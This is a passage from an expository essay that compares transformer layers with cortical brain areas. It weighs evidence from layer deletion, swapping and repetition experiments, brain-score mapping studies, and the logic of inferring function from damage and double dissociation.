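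Llama's layers look far more interchangeable than Qwen's by both distances, yet deleting three of them, chosen by the interchange ranking, did four times as much damage. This makes sense because replacing the second layer with the first causes an error of roughly F − G, while deleting it causes an error of roughly G. If F and G are large and nearly equal, either layer can replace the other, but the model needs both. A small replacement distance is therefore evidence that two layers do similar work, but not that one of them is unnecessary.

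### How training separates the tests

Garcia tracked replacement distance minus interchange distance during the training of two 24-layer Pythia models. For neighbouring layers, this difference rose from 0.035 to 0.263 in Pythia-410M and from 0.034 to 0.403 in Pythia-1.4B.

Some of this growth is unavoidable, because an untrained model gives almost every token the same small probability whatever its layers do, so rearranging them can't change the output much. It is more informative to start the comparison after 1,000 training steps, when the model has begun to learn. Across pairs up to three places apart, the gap in Pythia-1.4B was −0.005 at that point and 0.347 at the end of training, and it grew for 92% of the pairs. Garcia suggests that training gives layers functions that other layers can't duplicate, while the order of neighbouring layers still matters fairly little.

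The gap varies widely between pairs, which the average does not show. At the end of training, the larger model had a higher average gap than the smaller one but a lower median (0.067 against 0.148). Most neighbours had become more similar by this measure, and a few pairs had become very different. Describing all the layers of such a model as either specialised or uniform would be misleading.

Swapping two layers does not always change the output less than replacing them. In models that Garcia trained from scratch, swapping neighbours changed the output much less than replacing them, but swapping layers three places apart changed it slightly more. The expectation that swapping has the smaller effect rests on an approximation that assumes small updates and weak interactions, and this approximation becomes less reliable as more layers lie between the pair.

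The comparison between Llama and Qwen has some weaknesses. Garcia used 100 short prompts and only neighbouring layers for Llama, but 500 longer prompts and pairs up to three places apart for Qwen. The perplexities come from about 5,000 words of text. The Qwen result also depends on how the ranking is applied, because an interchange-guided choice that spread the deletions across the model raised perplexity by 15% instead of 10%. For GPT-2-Medium, Garcia reports a rank correlation of −0.23 between replacement distance and the damage from deletion and treats this as support for the method, although a negative correlation would normally mean that deleting layers with smaller replacement distances does more damage. The correlations were positive in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen3-8B. These problems don't affect the main point that the tests are different, which follows from their definitions.

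### A transformer that needs its order

Some transformers stop working well when their layers are reordered. *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied TabPFN-3, a transformer for tabular data. Given rows with known labels, such as patients with and without a disease, it predicts the labels of new rows without further training. Its main part has 24 layers and, like a language model, a residual stream of constant width.

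On 60 datasets, shuffling TabPFN-3's layers reduced mean accuracy from 0.806 to 0.650, and reversing them reduced it to 0.682. The normal order was better than the shuffled one on 58 of the datasets. The shuffle apparently covered all 24 layers, including the first and last, and moving those harms language models too. The result is therefore not directly comparable with shuffles of Llama2's middle layers, and it doesn't show that TabPFN-3's middle layers are unusually sensitive.

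But shuffling layers does seem to damage TabPFN-3 differently from Llama2. When the researchers read TabPFN-3's prediction after only the third of its 24 layers, accuracy was 80.4%, 7 points below the final 87.4%. Shuffling lowered accuracy by almost 16 points. The two comparisons use different sets of datasets, but the gap suggests that layers in the wrong order spoil a prediction that was already mostly available. In Llama2, by contrast, running the middle layers in random order worked better than skipping them.

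Running one TabPFN-3 layer repeatedly in place of all 24 lowered performance by an average of 8.8 points on ten datasets. The change ranged from a loss of 31 points on one dataset to a gain of 2 on another. An easy dataset may need little more than the first layers provide, so repeating a layer would do harm only if it destroyed that information. Gong, Gu and colleagues conclude that the later layers are an ordered sequence of distinct operations. That is reasonable for this model, and it shows that layer order can matter even with a residual stream.

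### Repeating blocks of layers

Layers can also be run more than once. David Noel Ng reports in *LLM Neuroanatomy* (2026) that he reached first place on a public ranking of open language models in mid-2024 by running a block of seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B twice, without changing any weights. Repeating just one layer almost never helped. Ng concluded that the middle of the model contains circuits, groups of layers that carry out one operation together, so repeating one layer repeats only part of the operation.

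This comparison is confounded because repeating a block of seven layers adds seven times as much computation as repeating one layer. The follow-up, *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), also weakens the original finding. Ng searched thousands of arrangements of the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B and remeasured the best 397 on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 questions about people's emotions in social situations. The table shows the four arrangements with the best results for their size.

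| Layers run twice | Extra layers | Arithmetic gain | Emotion gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.095 |
| 31 to 33 | 3 | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| 30 to 34 | 5 | 0.028 | 0.098 |
| 26 to 33 | 8 | 0.028 | 0.101 |

Repeating layer 33 alone produced 94% of the largest gain on the emotion questions. Ng takes the table to confirm that there is a small, well-defined circuit around layers 30 to 34. But if the recipe analogy were right, repeating one step shouldn't have worked nearly as well as repeating the whole recipe.

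The measurements may also be unreliable. Ng had earlier tried repeating each layer individually, including layer 33, and scored the results on 16 emotion questions. No repeat raised the score by more than 0.013, so the gain from repeating layer 33 was at least seven times as large on the longer test. He also picked the four winners using the same questions that supply their scores, which tends to favour arrangements that scored well on those questions by chance.

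*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) interprets similar results as refinement. It reruns a chosen range of layers in models with unchanged weights, blending old and new states to keep the process stable, and finds modest but consistent gains on several benchmarks. If each layer improves a shared estimate, extra passes should improve it further, and no distinct circuit is necessary. However, when Sun and colleagues ran Llama2-7B's middle layers two or three times, it never did better than the intact model.

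The two readings make different predictions about the order of the repeats. Suppose a block consists of layers A, B and C. Repeating the whole block gives ABCABC, while repeating each layer in place gives AABBCC. Both run each layer twice. If the layers nearly commute, as they should when they are making small independent corrections, the two orders should give about the same result. If B depends on A's output and the next A depends on C's output, only ABCABC repeats the whole operation.

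*Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) compared two ways of repeating layers in a 28-layer model. Running layers 9 to 17 as a block four times, instead of once, raised accuracy on longer reasoning problems by 8.7 points, from 70.0% to 78.7%. Repeating each layer in place gained only 0.8 to 1.7 points with the same amount of computation. The in-place repeats moved the state at least twice as far as the block did, so their smaller gain wasn't because they changed the state too little.

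This is good evidence that the layers in the block depend on one another, at least for problems with many steps. But these models learned to loop during training, so the result may not apply to models like Ng's, which learned to use each layer only once. The result also doesn't support a sharply bounded circuit, because a shorter block, layers 10 to 16, gained 8.6 points and its final accuracy wasn't reliably different.

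A model can also refine an estimate over repeated passes while the layers within each pass do different things. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that in many looped models, each layer of the repeated block settles toward its own state. The model then goes through the same cycle of states on every loop, and each loop repeats stages of processing like those of an ordinary model.

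It is less clear which blocks are most useful to repeat. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) divided a 24-layer network into six blocks of four layers and trained it further with one block repeated. The middle blocks, layers 8 to 11 and 12 to 15, usually worked best. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, duplicated only the attention sublayers and often found a significant improvement when they did this in the initial layers. Repetition can therefore help outside the middle of a model, and a gain from it isn't enough alone to identify the layers that do the reasoning.

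### What tolerance implies about specialisation

When layers can change places without much harm, they can use states from other depths and their interactions matter little. They may still do different jobs, as the earlier numerical example with two small layers showed.

Sensitivity to order is more informative. Swapping two identical layers has no effect, so if a swap does harm, the layers must differ. Reordering harms arithmetic in Llama2 and almost everything in TabPFN-3, which is evidence against the idea that depth is one operation repeated many times. A failed replacement is more direct evidence, because it shows that the copied layer writes something the model can't use in that position.

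Layers can make different updates without being specialised in the neuropsychologist's sense, which requires a part to matter more for some tasks than for others. For example, two layers could store unrelated facts and contribute equally to every benchmark. Even the arithmetic results concern whole stretches of layers, so they can't show that any particular layer does arithmetic.

The assumption of separate parts is that each part has its own code and does its own work. Most middle layers of a language model seem to lack their own code, since other layers can use their output, but many do work that their neighbours can't. Finding that layers share a code therefore doesn't rule out different functions, though each function may not fit inside a single layer.

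## How separate cortical areas are, and what a layer might correspond to

Cortical areas differ sharply from the middle layers of a language model only if each area has its own code as well as its own function. Neuroscientists disagree about how far this is true. An area may also be the wrong thing to compare with a layer, because other divisions of the brain resemble layers in ways that areas do not.

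### Evidence for separate areas

Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen published the best-known wiring diagram of the cortex in 1991, in *Distributed hierarchical processing in the primate cerebral cortex*. Their diagram combines many anatomical studies of the macaque visual system and shows 32 areas with 305 known connections. If every area sent fibres to every other, there would be 992. The average area in the diagram therefore receives input from nine or ten others, whereas layer 20 of a transformer can use the output of every earlier layer.

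Felleman and Van Essen ordered the areas by the laminae in which the connecting fibres end. Forward connections mostly end in lamina 4, near the middle of the cortex's thickness, and backward connections mostly end outside it. They used this difference to order each connected pair of areas, which gave a hierarchy of ten cortical levels with V1 at the bottom. This hierarchy is the anatomical basis of the stage-from-position rule.

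Recordings support the early part of that order. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, pooled data from 12 laboratories that had trained 139 mice on the same task. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. In the 201 brain areas with enough usable recordings, the researchers tested whether, and how soon, activity distinguished left from right. Activity did so after about 34 milliseconds in the lateral geniculate nucleus, 42 in V1, and 57 and 78 in two higher visual areas.

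People whose brain damage is confined to the language areas lose linguistic abilities but keep mathematics, general reasoning and the ability to work out what others are thinking, according to studies cited in *From Language to Cognition* (2025). No one has found a single middle transformer layer whose deletion removes one ability so selectively. However, "the language areas" are a network of several regions, so these patients are better evidence for separate networks than for separate areas. Stanford's *The Brain Doesn’t Think the Way You Think It Does* calls it undisputed that damage to the visual cortex impairs sight and damage to the hippocampus impairs memory. But it adds that memory also depends on other brain networks, and that researchers are finding that the hippocampus matters for a growing number of other processes.

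Even the defenders of discrete areas don't claim that each one has a single psychological function. Van Essen and Glasser hold that each area's internal and external wiring lets it perform a unique set of computations. Petersen and colleagues say that the idea of "cortical areas with singular functionality" that match psychological concepts is one of the assumptions that violate the principles of cortical organisation. An area could compute something unique and still take part in reading, navigation and face recognition, so separate areas can overlap a great deal in what they are used for.

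### Evidence for overlap

The visual hierarchy is not a strict sequence. V1 connects directly to MT, an area a few levels up that responds to motion, and some fibres reach MT from the lateral geniculate nucleus without passing through V1. In 1996 Claus Hilgetag, Marc O'Neill and Malcolm Young used a computer to search for the orderings that best satisfied Felleman and Van Essen's rules, and found more than 150,000 that did equally well. The anatomy shows which areas are near the bottom, but leaves much of the order above them uncertain.

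Areas also keep working after the first wave of activity has passed. Kohitij Kar and colleagues reported in 2019 that pictures that monkeys recognise easily but feedforward image classifiers get wrong take about 30 milliseconds longer to become decodable in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area. They attributed the delay to recurrent processing, meaning signals that loop within an area or return from later ones. An area that starts with a poor estimate of the object and improves it over time closely resembles iterative refinement.

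Information about a decision is spread more widely still. In the mouse data, Meshulam and colleagues tested which neurons responded to one variable when the others stayed the same. Only 0.5% of neurons responded to the side on which the pattern appeared, but 4%, spread across many regions, responded to the animal's upcoming choice. The researchers could read the wheel's speed from activity in 163 of 201 regions, and in nearly all regions they could read whether the mouse had just received a reward. They conclude that the data rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems supports a given behaviour.

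*Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* (Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues, 2024) found that this spread can depend on learning. The study recorded from mice that were learning to report a change in an ambiguous visual scene. After learning, sparse groups of neurons in most brain areas added up the evidence for a change, many in parallel. A region's tissue also doesn't always predict its activity. *New maps of brain activity challenge century-old anatomical boundaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of thousands of neurons in the mouse prefrontal cortex. Their activity matched the flow of information better than it matched the borders visible under a microscope.

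These findings count less against separate cortical areas than they might seem to, for two reasons. First, an experimenter may be able to read a signal from a region where it has no effect, as with the decoders trained on language models. Meshulam and colleagues say that their data can't determine whether different systems make specific contributions to a decision. Second, the strongest choice signals were in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, while many cortical areas carried relatively weak ones. The mouse results are therefore better evidence against assigning a decision to one region than for cortical areas being alike.

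Evidence that information is spread across many cortical areas does not show that those areas share a format. In a transformer, the 500th number in the residual stream after layer 10 is the same coordinate as the 500th number after layer 20, so an experimenter can feed one layer's output to another. No neuron in V1 has a counterpart of that kind in motor cortex. To compare the two areas, researchers must fit a separate decoder to each, and separate decoders can find the same information in different codes. The cortex may well distribute information as widely as a residual stream does, but it appears to do so by copying and recoding it.

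### Silencing an area and watching it recover

The assumption of clean removal sometimes fails in brains too. Hu and colleagues, in a paper comparing the logic of inference in neuroscience and interpretability, describe a 2016 experiment by Li and colleagues on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in ALM, a part of the motor cortex, predicts the movement. Li and colleagues disrupted this activity by silencing ALM in one hemisphere for part of the wait. When the silencing ended, the activity quickly returned to its usual pattern. When they silenced ALM in both hemispheres, the activity did not recover before the wait ended.

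The comparison shows that each hemisphere can hold the plan and that either can restore the other. An experimenter who silenced only one side might have concluded that ALM hardly mattered. The backup attention heads in GPT-2 small create the same problem, because removing the three main heads barely changed the model's answer until the backups were removed too. In the mouse, however, the silenced area itself resumes its normal activity, whereas a deleted layer or head stays inactive and other components compensate for it.

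Other regions can also restore the plan. *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex* reports that disrupting the cerebellum with light also disturbed ALM, and that ALM's activity recovered rapidly once the light went off. Disrupting both sides of the cerebellum didn't prevent this recovery, so the other hemisphere's cerebellar loop can't have been the only source. The paper suggests that other cortical regions, or perhaps the basal ganglia, retained the information.

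A second example from Hu and colleagues shows that a sudden intervention can also exaggerate an area's importance. Otchy and colleagues found in 2015 that silencing a song region in zebra finches immediately disrupted their singing, but permanently destroying it caused only a temporary deficit. Since the birds could eventually sing without the region, the immediate failure doesn't show that song depends on it. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden loss of input disrupted circuits further along. Deleting a layer from a frozen model resembles the sudden silencing, because the remaining layers have no chance to adjust their weights.

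These experiments weaken the claim that areas are independent modules, but they don't show that an area is equivalent to a layer. They involve particular regions and tasks, and the lasting deficits of stroke patients show that recovery is often incomplete. Removing a cortical area is only approximately clean, and how good the approximation is varies across the cortex, as it does between the first and second halves of Llama 3.1 70B.

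### Transplanted cortex and rerouted vision

Moving a piece of cortex is the nearest biological counterpart to running a layer in the wrong position. In 1991 Bradley Schlaggar and Dennis O'Leary transplanted visual cortex from late fetal rats into the part of newborn rats' cortex that handles touch. The tissue connected to the touch pathway and developed barrels, which are clusters of cells that each correspond to one whisker and don't normally occur in visual cortex. O'Leary and Brent Stanfield had already shown that the new location also affects a transplant's outputs. Neurons moved from visual cortex to the sensorimotor region kept connections to the spinal cord that they would normally have lost, and neurons moved in the opposite direction lost theirs.

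The location of cortical tissue doesn't determine all of its properties. In 1994 Michel Cohen-Tannoudji and colleagues followed a genetic marker that is normally active only in the touch area of the mouse cortex. The marker still became active in tissue that was taken from that area early in development and transplanted elsewhere.

Mriganka Sur's group left the cortex in place and changed its input. They operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from one or both eyes grew into the auditory part of the thalamus, which passes signals to auditory cortex. In adulthood, many neurons in the ferrets' auditory cortex responded to the orientation of edges and formed an orientation map, though a less orderly one than in normal visual cortex. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether such ferrets could see with their auditory cortex. They rerouted vision in only one hemisphere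 and trained the animals through the normal hemisphere to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. When a light appeared where only the rerouted hemisphere could detect it, the ferrets went to the spout for light, though their vision there was coarser than normal.

The transplants and rerouted ferrets show what a piece of cortex can become as it develops, so they don't establish that areas are as interchangeable as layers. The tissue in both kinds of experiment was still developing. Its neurons grew new connections and had weeks or months in which experience could shape their responses. A swapped layer keeps the weights it had and has to process the next token with them, so a swap shows what a trained layer can already do.

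A better counterpart in a transformer would be to exchange two layers before training, or very early in it, and then train the model as usual. This should make little difference, because the layers of a standard transformer start with the same design and different random weights. The experiments with young animals suggest that cortical areas also begin more alike than they end up, but they don't test whether adult areas could change places.

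Nobody has tested what happens when areas of adult cortex are reordered, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could, since moving the tissue would cut every fibre that enters or leaves it. Reordering would probably be disastrous, given how precisely V1's map matches its inputs. But the popular contrast between transformer layers that tolerate reordering and cortical areas that don't is based on measurements of the layers alone.

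### An area, a moment or a lamina

A layer might correspond to a cortical area, but it might instead correspond to a single time step in the activity of one recurrent population of neurons. Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio proposed this in 2016, in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*. If every block of a residual network has the same weights, then h_(l+1) = h_l + F(h_l), where F is the same in every block. The same equation describes a recurrent network in which one population repeatedly updates its own state, so each layer corresponds to a time step. Liao and Poggio trained networks with shared weights on image recognition, and these did about as well as ordinary residual networks despite having far fewer weights. They conjectured that moderately deep recurrent networks are a plausible model of the visual pathway that recognises objects.

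Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, similarly treated the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B as a system that evolves over 64 steps, two per layer. For each of the stream's 4,096 numbers, they measured the correlation across many texts between its value at one step and its value at the next. The correlations were typically above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. When they pushed the state away from its usual path in a two-dimensional summary of the stream, it tended to return in the lower layers, much as activity in the silenced motor cortex did.

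Some of their evidence for brain-like dynamics is weaker. They plotted each number against its rate of change and found that the curve circled about 11 times across the model's layers. But anything that rises and falls traces loops in such a plot, because the point moves right when the rate of change is positive and left when it is negative. The loops therefore show that the numbers fluctuate, but not that the model contains the kind of rhythmic circuit neuroscientists look for in motor cortex.

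The main difficulty for this candidate is the subscript, because each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, while a real population of neurons keeps nearly the same connections from one tenth of a second to the next. The differences between layers matter, since Llama2-7B's performance fell to chance when copies of its centre layer replaced its other middle layers. The looped transformers described earlier fit the comparison better because they reuse a block, but the layers within that block still do different things.

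A third possibility is that a layer corresponds to one lamina, taken across the whole cortex. Laminae have different roles. In a typical sensory area, input from the thalamus arrives mainly in lamina 4 and passes to laminae 2 and 3. Many neurons in laminae 2 and 3 have long-range connections to other areas, which Dehaene and Naccache emphasise in their account of consciousness. Lamina 5 sends much of the output to the rest of the brain. Every lamina extends through most areas, so it helps process sights, sounds and movements, just as a transformer layer processes every token whatever the text is about.

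The resemblance doesn't go much further. Cortical laminae contain different types of cells, while transformer layers share one design. A signal goes through the laminae again in each area, and each lamina receives only what other neurons send it, whereas a transformer layer receives a running sum of everything computed so far. The table compares the three candidates.

| Property of a transformer layer | Cortical area | Time step of one population | Lamina |
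|---|---|---|---|
| Has its own weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has the same design as the others | Largely | Yes | No |
| Adds to a state that persists | Not in general | Yes | No |
| Takes part in all processing | No | Yes, within its area | Yes |
| Runs once, in a fixed order | Roughly, in the first wave | Yes | No |

A time step in a population of neurons matches a layer on most of these properties, including those that make layers tolerant of deletion and reordering. The exception is that each layer has its own weights, which give layers different functions. A layer is perhaps closest to a time step in a population whose connections change completely between steps, which doesn't happen in the brain.

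### Matching layers to areas

Many researchers have looked for the correspondence in data instead. They usually proceed in four steps:

1. Record brain activity while people listen to a story.
2. Run the text of the story through a language model and save the state after each layer for every word.
3. For each layer and each brain region, fit a linear regression that predicts the region's activity from the layer's states, using only part of the story.
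4. Predict the activity in the rest of the story and correlate the prediction with the recording. The correlation is called the brain score.

A region's preferred layer is the one with the highest brain score for that region. If layers corresponded to areas, the preferred layer should be early for regions near the ear and later for regions that process meaning. Several studies have reported such patterns. For example, Antonello and colleagues found in 2021 that early representations matched auditory cortex best, while later ones matched regions across the temporal, parietal and prefrontal cortex, according to the review in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026).

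The most striking positive result concerns time. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, used electrodes that surgeons had placed on the brains of epilepsy patients, which record far faster changes than a scanner can. The patients listened to a 30-minute podcast. For each of the 48 layers of GPT2-XL, the researchers found the moment, relative to the start of a word, at which the layer's states best predicted activity. They report these correlations between a layer's depth and its best moment, for words that the model had predicted correctly:

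| Region | Electrodes | Correlation of depth with time |
|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near early auditory cortex | 28 | −0.24 (not significant) |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | 46 | 0.85 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 |

In the temporal pole, the first layer matched activity best about 100 milliseconds before the word began, and the last layer about 400 milliseconds after. Llama 2 gave similar results. In *Scaling and Context Steer LLMs Along the Same Computational Path*, Raugel and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models and found the same order, with early layers matching early brain responses and deep layers matching later ones. They also found it in state-space models, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, so it doesn't depend on attention.

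These correlations look stronger than they are, because 48 layers that each make a small change to the same stream are not 48 independent observations. Goldstein and colleagues ran one of their significance tests by shuffling the layer numbers, but this doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes that every order of the layers is equally likely by chance. Their other checks are more convincing. The effect remained in a statistical model that allowed for differences between electrodes and between patients. They also made artificial layers by blending the first and last layers in varying proportions, and these showed a weaker relation between depth and time than the real layers did. This makes it unlikely that the result comes only from a gradual shift from the previous word to the current one.

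In Goldstein and colleagues' data, almost the full sequence of layers unfolds within a single region, and again in another region over a longer period. They suggest that a recurrent network may better describe an area's internal computation, with the sequence spread over time instead of over layers. They allow that long-range connections between areas could also produce the sequence. Either way, their data support matching a layer to a time step rather than to an area.

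### A study that found no progression

Yang and colleagues directly tested how well layers match cortical areas in three languages. They used existing brain scans of 49 English speakers, 35 Mandarin speakers and 28 French speakers, who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language. They divided the brain into 416 regions and computed a brain score for each of the 12 layers of multilingual BERT. In all three languages, the model predicted activity in much the same network of regions. But for most pairs of layers, the scores did not differ significantly in most regions.

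The preferred layers didn't form a hierarchy either. The regions that preferred early layers included part of the superior temporal gyrus in Mandarin, frontal regions in English and occipital regions in French. In 88 to 92% of regions, depending on the language, resampling the participants usually gave the same preferred layer, so the preferences weren't simply noise from a few participants. Yang and colleagues also report that the stability of a region's preference was uncorrelated between languages. This is only an indirect test of whether regions prefer the same layers across languages, because a region could prefer the same layer in English and French but do so more reliably in one of them. GPT-2 gave similar results. Mistral-7B showed larger differences between layers in some regions, but no orderly progression.

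The results suggest that the brain scores depend largely on information that survives from layer to layer, such as the meanings of individual words. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context, predicted brain activity as well as BERT's last layer or slightly better. BERT's representations did change across its 12 layers, but what changed wasn't what mattered most for predicting the scans. Context did contribute something. In English, there were 46 regions where the last layer explained activity that the input embeddings couldn't, and none where the reverse was true.

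The study can't rule out a finer correspondence. Its scores were very low. The highest average for any large network of regions was 0.038, so the model explained about 0.14% of the variation. Scans are too noisy for any model to come near 100%, but differences between layers are hard to detect when scores are this low. The scanner also took only one image every two seconds, during which a narrator speaks several words, and BERT received only one sentence at a time. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that studies using faster recordings have found hierarchical effects. Their result counts against a simple map from layers to areas that any good scan should reveal, which is the map that the analogy between depth and cortical position relies on.

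Newer evidence makes a map from layers to cortical areas even less likely. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) found that the whole-brain match was best at intermediate layers in all three of its models. When people were listening, the match with primary auditory cortex rose again near the output layers. If depth corresponded to position in the cortex, layers near the output should not resemble the earliest auditory area.

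### Inside a single block

Most of these studies use the state after a whole layer. In *The Mind's Transformer*, Chen and Sivakumar (2026) examined 13 intermediate states inside each layer of 21 language models, from the first normalization through attention to the feed-forward sublayer. In more than 90% of the voxels (small cubes of scanned tissue) in sensory and language regions, an intermediate state predicted activity better than the state after the whole layer.

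That figure is weak evidence on its own. If the usual state were one of 13 equally good candidates and noise determined which one matched best, another state would beat it in 12 cases out of 13, or 92%. The pattern across the brain is harder to explain by chance. States early in the attention sublayer matched sensory areas best, and states late in the feed-forward sublayer matched association areas, which combine information from several senses. The largest effect came from including each token's position in the vectors that attention heads use to search for relevant tokens. This raised the share of auditory cortex for which these vectors were the best predictor from 8% to 74%, so part of the match may reflect the timing of words more than their content.

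If *The Mind's Transformer* is right, the order from sensory to association cortex appears within a single layer. That order could then repeat in the next layer, and a researcher who compared only whole layers would find that every layer matched a broad mixture of areas, which is roughly what Yang and colleagues found. A single layer would also be comparable to one pass through much of the cortical hierarchy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a layer corresponds to one area in it.

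### Why a shared stream blurs the match

The residual equation predicts some of this blurring. Suppose activity in a region tracks something a 12-layer model first computes at layer 5. Since the information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, a regression can find it in the state after layer 5 and after every later layer. The brain scores should be low up to layer 4, jump at layer 5 and then stay level, and which of the last eight layers scores highest will depend on noise.

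Suppose one region's activity tracks something first computed at layer 5, and noise makes each layer from 5 to 12 equally likely to be its preferred layer. The preferred layer will then be 8.5 on average. For a second region, whose activity tracks something first computed at layer 9, the average will be 10.5. The average gap is therefore two layers, although the true gap is four, and in any one experiment the first region could easily appear to prefer a later layer than the second. Using each layer's update instead of the state would avoid the problem.

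Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024) made nearly that comparison in *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*. They used BERT to predict brain activity in existing scans of 63 people listening to stories, first from the state after each layer and then from only the outputs of the layer's attention heads, before the model adds them to the stream. They controlled for the sounds and the rate of the words. Predictions from the states improved with depth in most language regions and were best in late layers, which the researchers took as a sign that the layers don't map cleanly onto a cortical hierarchy. With the attention outputs, the average preferred layer (the one that gave the best predictions) fell from 8.9 to 7.2. Prediction scores also changed almost twice as much from one layer to the next, and the preferred layers increased across the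 cortex in a more orderly way.

This is the best evidence that layers and areas have something in common, and it came from measuring what each layer contributes. But attention outputs leave out the feed-forward sublayer, and Kumar and colleagues warn that trends across layers give only a coarse view, because individual heads in the same layer do very different things. An orderly average preference also doesn't show that particular layers correspond to particular areas.

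### Reading a stage from a position

In the cortex, an area's position indicates its stage of processing reasonably well during the first tenth of a second of vision, when activity passes through the areas in roughly the order that anatomy predicts. After that, an area may be improving its own earlier response or receiving signals from areas above it, so its position no longer determines its stage.

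For transformer layers, the inference works only at the coarse scale that the deletion and swapping experiments suggested. It can distinguish the ends of a model from its middle, but not one middle layer from its neighbours. A high brain score with an early or late cortical area can't make the inference more precise, because the states of many other layers would score almost as well.

A researcher who wants to claim that a layer performs an early or late step should measure the layer's update and check whether later computation fails when the layer runs at a different position, rather than infer the step from the layer's number. Such tests show that order matters in TabPFN-3 and in Llama2's arithmetic.

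## Inferring function from damage

If a model can no longer add after an experimenter deletes one of its layers, it is tempting to conclude that the layer does addition. Getting there takes three claims, each stronger than the last:

1. Removing layer A impairs task 1.
2. The model needs A for task 1.
3. A performs a step of task 1.

Claim 1 is an observation. Claim 2 also requires clean removal, which can fail even if no other layer compensates. Write F̄ for A's average update over many texts, and split its update into

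F(h) = F̄ + (F(h) − F̄)

A's update consists of a constant, F̄, and a part that varies with the text. Only the varying part can carry information about a particular addition problem, but deleting A removes both parts, and the later layers were trained with F̄ always present. If deleting A ruins addition but replacing its update with F̄ doesn't, the later layers needed the constant rather than anything A computed from the text.

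When we say a model needs A, we also assume that the rest of the model stays as it is. A model may fail without A while its weights are frozen, but relearn the task after brief retraining, much as the zebra finches in the previous section regained their song. A model that does well without A may still use A when it is intact, because self-repair can hide the loss.

Claim 3 goes further, because a part can be necessary for a task without performing any operation specific to it. A language model needs its first layer for addition, but also for everything else it does. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. An ablation can establish relevance by showing that behaviour changes, but several accounts of what the component does may predict the same change. To establish a role, they recommend first stating the supposed operation, then using it to predict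 where and when the effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay about the same.

Suppose someone thinks layer 20 adds information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Deleting the layer should then cause agreement errors without changing which verb appears. Replacing the layer's update on a singular sentence with its update on a matching plural sentence should change "is" to "are". A layer that only kept the residual stream in a usable format might pass the deletion test, but it would fail the replacement test.

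### Double dissociation

*Vocabulary and the Brain* (2016) states the strong form of this inference, calling double dissociation "a general indication of modular, independent systems". In one of its examples, damage in one area leaves some patients able to speak but not sing, and damage in another leaves others able to sing but not speak.

Teuber wanted the second patient because a task may suffer more simply by being harder. Llama2's loss of arithmetic after its layers were out of order is open to exactly this objection, since it is a single dissociation and arithmetic may just be fragile. But a second patient doesn't always answer it. In *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice examined how two patients could show opposite patterns after losing different amounts of one resource. These invented scores illustrate the problem:

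| Resource left | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 60% (patient X) | 90 | 70 |
| 30% (patient Y) | 20 | 50 |

Suppose two tasks depend on the same resource, and patient X has lost more on task 2 than on task 1, while patient Y has lost more on task 1 than on task 2. That meets the usual definition of a double dissociation, even though the tasks share a resource. Shallice therefore compared the patients on each task and required X to do better than Y on one and worse on the other. These patients don't meet that requirement if X does better on both. If both scores rise with the resource, the patient with more of it can't do worse on either task, so a real crossover rules out a single shared resource. This stricter test is the right one for layers, because deleting some layers does far more damage than deleting others.

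Even a double dissociation doesn't show that a system has one module per task. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), David Plaut damaged a small neural network that he and Shallice had trained to read 40 words by way of their meanings. One set of connections led from letters to meaning, and another formed a loop that cleaned up a rough version of the meaning. Damage to the first set impaired reading of abstract words more, while severe damage to the loop impaired reading of concrete words more. But the network used both sets for every word. Concrete words relied more on the loop because they had more features of meaning. Plaut also found that equally large random lesions in the same place had quite different effects, so the result of a single lesion can be misleading.

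The double dissociation did reveal a real difference between the two sets of connections. Both sets help to process any word, but they do so in different ways, and neither was a store of abstract or concrete words.

Two layers that write to one stream can produce the same pattern. In this invented example, the stream holds two numbers and starts at (0, 0). The model passes task 1 if the first number ends at 3 or more, and task 2 if the second number does. In the overlapping model, layer A adds (3, 2) and layer B adds (2, 3), so both layers contribute to both tasks. In the divided model, A adds (5, 0) and B adds (0, 5).

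| | Overlapping model | Divided model | Task 1 (both models) | Task 2 (both models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | Pass | Pass |
| A deleted | (2, 3) | (0, 5) | Fail | Pass |
| B deleted | (3, 2) | (5, 0) | Pass | Fail |
| Both deleted | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Fail | Fail |

Both models show a perfect double dissociation, because each deletion makes the model fail one task and still pass the other. In the overlapping model, the pass mark turns a 60–40 split into a fail on one task and a pass on the other. The conclusion that A handles task 1 and B handles task 2 would therefore be correct only for the divided model.

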